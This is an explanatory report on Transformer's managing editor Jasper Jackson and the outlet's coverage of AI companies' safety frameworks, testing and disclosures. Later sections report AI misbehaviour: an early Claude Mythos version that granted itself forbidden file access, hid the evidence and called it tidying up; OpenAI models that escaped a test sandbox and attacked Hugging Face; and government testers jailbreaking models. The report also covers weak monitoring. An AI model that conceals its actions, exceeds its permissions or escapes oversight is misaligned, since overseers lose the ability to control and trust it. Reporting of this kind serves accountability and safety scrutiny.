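# Jasper Jackson and Transformer's reporting on AI companies' safety promises and conduct

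## Who is Jasper Jackson, and what is his part in Transformer's reporting on AI companies?

Jasper Jackson is a London journalist and the managing editor of Transformer, an online publication about the power and politics of AI. Much of its reporting follows the companies that build the most advanced AI systems: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Meta, which owns Facebook. All five have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Few laws require them to do any of this, so journalists, researchers and campaigners do most of the checking.

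Jackson contributes to that checking mainly as an editor. According to Transformer, he oversees day-to-day operations and edits the work of staff and freelance contributors, while Shakeel Hashim, the editor, leads the newsroom and its strategy. The articles on safety at the AI companies are bylined to Hashim, the reporter Celia Ford and other colleagues, or have no byline. An editor can change an article substantially, but readers cannot see which parts were changed, and they cannot infer Jackson's opinions from those of his colleagues.

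### From the media beat to AI

Jackson reported on the media before he covered AI. He was assistant media editor at the Guardian, then digital editor and later a freelance media columnist at the New Statesman, a British political weekly. He also worked at the publisher Briefing Media and at First Draft, a group that studied online misinformation. In January 2022 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, hired him as technology editor to run its Big Tech project, as Ahmed (2022) reported in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism appoints Jackson its tech editor*. According to the Bureau's *Why we're investigating*, the project aimed to gather evidence of where the big technology companies were going wrong and to report on people far from Silicon Valley who live with the results.

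One article from those years, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025), comes close to Transformer's later subject, although it concerns labour conditions rather than AI safety. In it, Jackson wrote about the people who remove violent and abusive posts from social networks. Moderators who reviewed Facebook posts in Kenya for a contractor called Sama had reported low pay and trauma, and they took Meta to court after losing their jobs. Meta then moved the work to another contractor, Teleperformance, at a secret site in Ghana. Lawyers who visited the workers called the conditions the worst they had seen in six years. Jackson wrote that technology companies respond to such exposures by promising to look after their workers, and that "those promises are worth very little". In replies he included, Teleperformance said that it ran a wellbeing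 programme and that base pay in Ghana was more than double the minimum wage, and Meta said its contracts required counselling and pay above the local industry standard.

### How a newsletter became a newsroom

Transformer began as a private weekly email in which Hashim, a former Economist journalist, summarized AI news for several hundred people in government, universities and non-profits. After a year, he opened it to everyone in 2024. In the launch post, he called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated" and said that AI needed regulation and that the people in charge of it needed more scrutiny. One of its first four articles was about safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI.

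In September 2025, Hashim announced "Transformer 2.0" on Transformer, a change from a mostly one-person weekly newsletter to a newsroom that would publish reported features and analysis through the week. Jackson joined as managing editor, Ford as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Jamie Condliffe as editor of a new section for outside opinion. The newsroom remains small. An April 2026 job advertisement on Transformer (2026) described a team of four and just over 11,000 subscribers, with a target of 20,000 by the end of the year.

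Transformer's staff publish a short statement of what they believe about AI risk. They see a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically reshape it, and they think such AI could pose risks to society as a whole. They don't claim to know the odds or the timing, and they say that staff members disagree among themselves. These beliefs are fairly mild, but they still affect what gets covered, because an editor who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but possible will cover a missed safety test that a business editor might pass over.

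Individual writers' views are easiest to identify in the Weekly Briefing, Transformer's newsletter. Each issue opens with a short argued piece, followed by a few shorter items, and the writer's name usually appears at the end of each. The rest is long, unsigned lists of news under headings such as "Policy" and "Industry", which mostly condense other outlets' reporting but sometimes include original reporting. For example, Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, the first issue after the relaunch, noted in an unsigned line that Anthropic had backed SB 53, then a California bill and now a law on transparency by developers of the most advanced models. The staff had asked every other leading developer whether it would do the same, and none did. Jackson may have contributed to that line, but the page doesn't credit him.

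### What Jackson has said under his own name

Jackson's traceable signed work for Transformer consists of one newsletter item and three short predictions. None of the four deals with how an AI company tests or restrains its models. His name appears on one of the twelve pieces that Transformer listed from 18 December 2025 into mid-January 2026, the article with the predictions. Two of the twelve list no author. In two issues of the Weekly Briefing from the summer of 2026, Hashim and the policy reporter Veronica Irwin sign the items and Jackson signs none.

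The newsletter item, from September 2025, is about British politics. Liz Kendall had just replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, and Jackson judged her "slightly less immediately concerned about AI" than Kyle. He cited her answer to a parliamentary question about the government's failure to legislate against catastrophic harms from AI, in which she talked about the technology's opportunities and promised protection only in general terms. He was more positive about the new junior minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who "by all accounts takes AI capabilities and risks very seriously". This suggests that Jackson approves of ministers taking the risks seriously.

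In *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, Hashim, Jackson and Ford (2026) made three forecasts each. Jackson's first was that the AI boom would deflate or burst, which he called "if not guaranteed, then highly likely". OpenAI's revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year, against a reported valuation of $830 billion. He noted that the consultancy Bain expected AI companies to fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion in yearly revenue they would need by 2030 to pay for their computing. His second forecast was that a crash would spread, since technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their books into vehicles that Wall Street firms finance. Third, he expected world models, AI systems with an internal model of how their surroundings behave, to share some attention with the language models behind today's chatbots.

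No crash had come by the summer of 2026, when Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Hashim had predicted in the same article that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would keep soaring, so the two senior editors publicly disagreed about the finances of the companies they cover. Jackson distinguished those finances from the technology, whose rate of progress he called "both impressive and terrifying". Only his colleagues' forecasts dealt with the companies' conduct or credibility. Hashim thought Anthropic would look silly if its bold timetable for powerful AI slipped, and Ford imagined, as a joke, a damaging leak of emails between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its new head of preparedness.

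Jackson comes closest to discussing AI companies and safety in a post on the social network Bluesky. Altman had said of AI-generated video that the only way OpenAI knew to soften its effects was "to get the world to experience it" and see what happened. On 8 October 2025 Jackson (2025) replied that a decent example of mitigation already existed. Google had built SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect, into its video generator, Veo 3, and Jackson thought something similar "would probably be quite easy to implement". This is a fair reply to Altman's claim that there was only one way, but it does less to solve the problem he described, because a watermark doesn't stop anyone from making a fake and helps only if somebody checks for it. A month later Jackson wrote that it would be nice if "OpenAI and others" heeded a call to action from Sam Gregory, who runs the human-rights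 video group Witness.

Jackson also uses the same account to promote articles that don't raise alarm about AI. He posted that he had enjoyed editing an essay by the economics writer Duncan Weldon, which argued that the backlash against AI would probably fail. He also shared an article by the freelance journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that said the risk of AI cyberattacks might be "a bit overhyped". By the summer of 2026, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* was covering an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

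### Who pays, and whether it matters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that funds and trains reporters, publishes Transformer, and Hashim sits on its leadership team. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook (GiveWell, 2017), which gives the funder a historical link to Meta.

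The links to OpenAI and Anthropic are more direct. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led that round and is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the fund among Tarbell's funders for 2024 and 2025. The same list includes the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

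The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticises Tarbell's fellowships, which pay for reporters at outlets such as NBC, but the same concern easily extends to Transformer, which Tarbell owns outright. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the paper that the centre keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". Hashim had been franker in the launch post, disclosing past work advising AI safety organisations and running communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose movement has long treated AI as a grave danger. Hashim wrote that no funder had editorial control, "but the potential for bias is there".

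Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders may not choose stories or see them before publication, and that an article must disclose the relationship if it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works there. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and reporters may not write about an AI company that employs their spouse. Before publishing criticism, reporters must put the claims to the person or company concerned and reflect the reply fairly. Transformer takes no advertising. Hashim followed the disclosure rule in September 2025, when he quoted a Future of Life Institute official on the Cruz bill. He remarked that the official was perhaps overstating the case and added that Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

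As worded, however, the rules cover stories about funders but not stories about companies in which the people behind the funders have invested, so a reporter could write about Anthropic without mentioning Moskovitz or Tallinn. Bias is more likely to come from donors choosing outlets that already share their concerns, which no rule of this kind can prevent. A donor who worries about AI has no need to interfere with an outlet whose founder already shared that worry. This is a reason to read Transformer's opinion pieces as argument, but it matters less for the factual reports, many of which rest on documents that the companies have published and anyone can check.

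### The promises the companies made

Much of this reporting concerns voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies are not legally required to keep. The central example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including all five named above, signed around an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models, define in advance the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish these plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about carrying them out, except where openness would increase the danger or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. The commitments include no penalties, and each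 company sets its own limits and judges when a model has exceeded them.

The plans that followed, known as safety frameworks, are companies' published rules for which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), predates Seoul. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which might include the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it or comes close, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security against theft, before going further. It reports the results in a system card published with the model. Each step depends on the company's own diligence, and Google has published such a report late. The company can also rewrite the rules, as Anthropic has done with the RSP. In July 2026, Transformer's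 *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, had cut requirements related to SB 53 from its framework, including protections for whistleblowers.

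## Have AI companies kept their promises to pause if a model is unsafe?

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe, and in February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise. Anthropic says its models had not yet reached the capability levels at which the promise would have become very hard to keep. So it is not known to have trained a model that its rules forbade. The dispute is about whether a company has kept a promise if it rewrites it before it becomes hard to keep.

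Shakeel Hashim reported the change in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He interviewed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, its chief scientist and the officer responsible for the RSP. Hashim thought Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms but also showed that voluntary promises to pause do not work.

### What Anthropic promised

In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Each higher level required stronger security against theft and stricter safeguards on release. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could meet the requirements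 for that model's level, it would pause training or delay release.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test for the next level every three months, and whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning somewhat before a model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the security for the next level was ready, training could continue. If not, Anthropic would pause and check whether the warning was false. It would write better tests if so, and otherwise would not resume training until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

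Anthropic's policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not count. Anthropic said in a footnote that the dangers of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because of the need to avoid a "race to the bottom". However, the board could amend any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

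Anthropic had already retreated from that footnote before 2026. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still promised to pause training if its security fell short, but said it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. This clause, which Hashim did not mention, makes the 2026 change less abrupt than his article suggests.

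### What is left of the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

According to Hashim, Anthropic will still hold itself to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. That is roughly right, but the promise applies only to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 of the policy defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a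 significant lead.

There is a second case, which Hashim left out. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither case covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic would lose most by pausing. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, and it has no duty to delay without good evidence that one does.

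Anthropic must still explain a decision to go ahead. If a major reason is that rivals are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report on the model's risks. When Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. These requirements do limit secrecy, but they would not stop a company whose board agrees with its managers.

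Later revisions slightly strengthened the commitment in some respects and weakened it in others. Since April 2026 the policy has said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold meant to match its definition of a highly capable model. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Sustaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed does not count, so Anthropic could depend heavily on AI for its research and still have no duty to pause.

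### Anthropic's case

Kaplan told Hashim that Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to "some kind of international treaty or legislation", but that this had not happened. The argument is that the world gains little when Anthropic holds back its dangerous models if other companies are releasing theirs. Kaplan also said it is better for the world if Anthropic stays at the frontier, where it can do safety research on the most advanced models and call for regulation. He thought that if it stopped while others went ahead, it would not have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all".

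Kaplan is right that no law required every company to pause, but some of what Anthropic wanted did happen. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing its new policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require companies to publish such rules. Those laws require disclosure but don't make companies pause.

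The argument that one more dangerous model adds little risk is strongest for misuse, since someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless company. It is weaker for theft and for models that act against their makers' wishes, because each new model is another that could be stolen or go wrong. Every company can also make this argument by pointing to its competitors, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic rightly calls this a collective action problem, but under its new policy it won't be the first to pause either.

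Kaplan's point about credibility seems even weaker. It applies more to a company that abandons the race than to one that pauses for some months to improve its security. In 2023, Anthropic had planned to keep serving customers with its existing models during a pause. A company that gave up revenue because of a danger might even be more convincing.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and led the rewriting of Anthropic's, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one model was safe. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Karnofsky thinks a company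 that paused in this zone would probably look as if it were crying wolf. He accepts that a unilateral pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic bound to it in advance.

Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. The higher safety levels seemed to require security that could withstand attacks by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Reaching a threshold would therefore have been extremely expensive for Anthropic, whose own staff decided whether a model had reached one. Karnofsky wrote that risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research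 centre GovAI, describes the same incentive for Anthropic not to declare that it had crossed a threshold.

This is the best argument for the change, but it is also a damaging admission. If a promise to pause tempts a company to underrate its models, the company could drop the promise or let someone else do the rating. Anthropic has mostly chosen the first. It has taken some steps towards the second. Outside experts must now review some of its risk reports, and the Trust has been able to request such a review since April. But the reviewers can only comment, and Anthropic's chief executive and Kaplan's office still decide in most cases.

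Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to work faster on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy. He offers Anthropic as some evidence of the first effect, because he believes it would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons without something like the RSP. He compares an over-ambitious policy to trying to set a world record in a 5K, when aiming for a personal best would produce a faster time.

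Whatever Karnofsky intended, Anthropic made the commitment to pause prominent. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, described the commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, and he concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also says the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not follow similar ones, but the emergency exception in the 2023 text was much narrower than that.

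### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some people who had relied on the promise think Anthropic broke it. In the comments on Karnofsky's post at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one person recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the RSP bound the company. Another said the change broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what. A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Karnofsky, through marriage, stood to become very rich from the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treated the revision as a question of trust, but noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

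Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it did not break the rules as written. But a promise to pause is useful to outsiders only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic had encouraged them to expect that it would keep its promise.

Hashim cared more about what Anthropic's decision meant for everyone else than about whether the company had been dishonest. He accepted that if OpenAI is willing to release something dangerous, Anthropic may not make matters worse by doing the same. But he thought the original RSP had set the right rule for the whole industry, and he declared that rule dead now that Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to build a model unless it was confident it could make it safe.

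He also accused Anthropic of "playing word games" by writing that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, when "will not" would be more accurate. He is right about pausing, because Anthropic needs nobody's permission to stop training a model. "Cannot" is more defensible when applied to security. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Anthropic can still decide not to build a model it is unable to secure, as it had promised.

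Hashim's broadest conclusion, that voluntary commitments "simply won't work", goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's promise led to better safeguards when they didn't threaten its place in the AI race, but it didn't make the company give up that place. Karnofsky would not dispute that failure, since he doesn't think either version of the policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. He and Hashim both think companies cannot be left to manage the risks alone, and they disagree mainly about how much was lost when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

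### Asking governments to do the stopping

If a company won't pause because laws are missing, it matters how hard it has pushed for those laws. Hashim had criticised Anthropic on this point a month earlier, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. In his 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had warned of bioterrorism, authoritarian takeovers and AI systems beyond human control. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. But he wanted to begin with laws that make companies more transparent and add stricter rules once there was more evidence.

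Hashim argued that the timetable was unrealistic. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, so he saw little reason to expect binding rules in less than one year. He granted that bad regulation can become "safety theater", that laws are hard to undo, and that the political will was lacking. But he thought Anthropic had a responsibility to help create that will and should not water down bills again. ChatGPT's launch is a rough starting point for timing a law, but the objection is sound. It became stronger in February, when Anthropic cited slow government action as a reason for loosening its own rules.

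By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have a way to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might come sooner than most institutions were ready for, although it was neither happening yet nor inevitable. A week later, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that Anthropic also wanted the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. This went well beyond the transparency laws that Amodei had proposed in January as a starting point.

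OpenAI's requests that month were harder to reconcile with each other. It called for an international organisation that could enable "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". Yet in a policy blueprint published a week earlier, it had said that the US government's testing body should evaluate the most capable models but not be able to "approve or block deployments".

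None of these proposals requires the company that made it to stop anything. The companies are asking governments to create a power that does not yet exist, and until governments do so, each company can continue as before. But a company that publicly asks for such a law will find it harder to oppose one later.

In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI will "slow or stop" the development or release of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. He said that OpenAI's safety framework requires this and that the company has done it before, but he gave no example. He also called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when to slow or stop, and acknowledged that the leading companies still largely set their own rules.

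This promise appears firmer than Anthropic's current one because Lehane attached no condition about rivals. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient, and it can revise the detailed terms of the framework that determine whether it must stop. Anthropic's 2023 policy was just as firm and far more precise about when training would stop, but it lasted less than two and a half years.

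The Seoul commitments, which also cover Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, make no exception for companies racing with rivals. Anthropic's new policy is therefore hard to reconcile with them, unless the company sets its limit for intolerable risk relative to what competitors are already doing. The commitments don't prevent Anthropic or the other four companies from doing that.

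## Do AI companies test their models and report the results as promised?

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other. Both companies had tested their models for dangerous abilities and published long system cards, as they had promised. But for some of the gravest risks, neither could say confidently whether its model had crossed the threshold for dangerous abilities. *Going in blind*, Transformer's Weekly Briefing the next day, argued in its unsigned lead item that "capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to evaluate whether they are dangerous". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, feared that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

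The briefing quoted the system cards accurately, but it left out most of what the companies did about their uncertainty. Including those steps would have made the companies look somewhat better. It also left out how Anthropic arrived at its main piece of evidence, a detail that would have made Anthropic look worse.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's tests mostly rule dangers out by giving a model tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones the company worries about. If the model fails them, it can't have reached the capability threshold and needs no further safeguards. If it passes, Anthropic has to look for other evidence.

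Anthropic had the most trouble with one threshold for Opus 4.6, the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reaches it must have level 3 security, and Anthropic must also argue in writing that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with the help of experimental software. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it run 300 times faster. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that these tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

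It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether the model could probably replace a junior researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the worrying answers. It reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and gave the final result as zero out of 16. Transformer mentioned the survey but not the five revised answers.

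METR later examined the questions for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", which covered 0% to 50%. The survey also referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards reassuring answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the zero was wrong. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

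METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. The record of public use is good evidence now, but it didn't exist when the model was released. METR's review was also less independent than it might have been because Anthropic could veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

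The survey mattered less than this suggests, because Anthropic didn't use it to avoid any safeguards. Opus 4.6 already had the required security, and Anthropic wrote the required case anyway. It published that case five days after releasing the model, though a safety argument would normally come first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was justified but that the system for deciding had "broken down". He thought every other company's system was worse.

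Two smaller details in the card show how much the testing depends on Anthropic's own judgement. One trial measured whether the model could help experts plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as a warning sign, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so it would have passed under either rule. Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software testing it, because they were short of time. The company admitted that a model with bad intentions could exploit this, but found no sign of them in Opus 4.6.

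### OpenAI's partial precaution

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two main danger levels, "High" and "Critical". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model reaches High for hacking if it removes the existing obstacles to large-scale attacks.

OpenAI tests for this with hacking competitions, simulated computer networks and a set of real flaws in web applications. A model has to do well on all three to count as High, but doing well doesn't prove that it is High, because real targets have better defences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage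 attacks.

OpenAI applied its High safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out. This was the right response to an unclear result. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring, and identity checks for people who often used its riskier abilities. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, needed only about ten hours to write a jailbreak, a message that gets a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

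All of these measures were meant to stop outsiders from misusing the model. OpenAI's framework also appeared to require protection against a model that misbehaves while OpenAI's own staff are using it, but the company was less cautious about this risk.

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies can be fined for violations, including misleading statements about their compliance. But each company still chooses its own safeguards and can change them, so the law enforces a company's current promises without requiring them to be good.

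Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The watchdog group said that a High rating for hacking required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and that OpenAI seemed not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

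OpenAI had included this interpretation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives some support to the claim that the wording was ambiguous, because it read the rule as the Midas Project did but qualified that reading with "probably".

The rest of the system card makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. But in the section on hacking, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours of work. OpenAI had assumed the worst about the model's hacking because it couldn't measure it properly, yet it made the opposite assumption about autonomy, which it could measure even less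 well. It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate if the safeguards were required. So if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI probably broke its framework.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). He and others thought the models might even have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged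 that the definition was vague about how serious the software flaws a model exploits must be. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this, but promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report the attack, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies must tell the state within 15 days about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong but didn't think the work was finished.

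In August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI's monitoring in February could not interrupt dangerous activity, but the company says that for a later model, Astra, it monitors all use by agents, including during training and testing, and can interrupt such activity.

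OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary for European rules. It says it uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises in a separate document may be able to argue that breaking them is not illegal.

### What outside testers can and can't check

OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, but the institute could not properly test the final version or confirm that its safeguards worked. Shakeel Hashim wrote about this in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). UK AISI had judged the model the world's most capable at individual hacking tasks, and its experts had found a jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked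 every serious jailbreak they had verified.

Hashim said that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe and that the company was "grading its own homework", though he did not say the model was dangerous. He praised OpenAI for letting outsiders test it at all. But a test of an earlier version can show only that the safeguards used to be weak, and even if UK AISI had found the final version unsafe, OpenAI would have been free to release it. Hashim thought that neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor any other developer should make that decision.

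Anthropic had restricted access to its own powerful hacking model, Claude Mythos, earlier that month. Celia Ford wrote in Transformer on 8 April that Anthropic called Mythos its "best-aligned model" but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Alignment is how reliably a model does what its makers intend. Anthropic compared Mythos to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. A very capable model may likewise misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

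Ford gave the example of an early version that inserted code giving itself permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to touch, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found patterns associated with "concealment" and "strategic manipulation". Anthropic published this embarrassing episode itself, which counts in favour of its reporting. The episode also shows why one reassuring figure, such as a low rate of bad behaviour, is not enough to establish that a model is safe.

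### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest dispute over disclosure came before Transformer's expansion, and other outlets reported it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, without a safety report. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, and its volunteers had asked their MPs to sign it.

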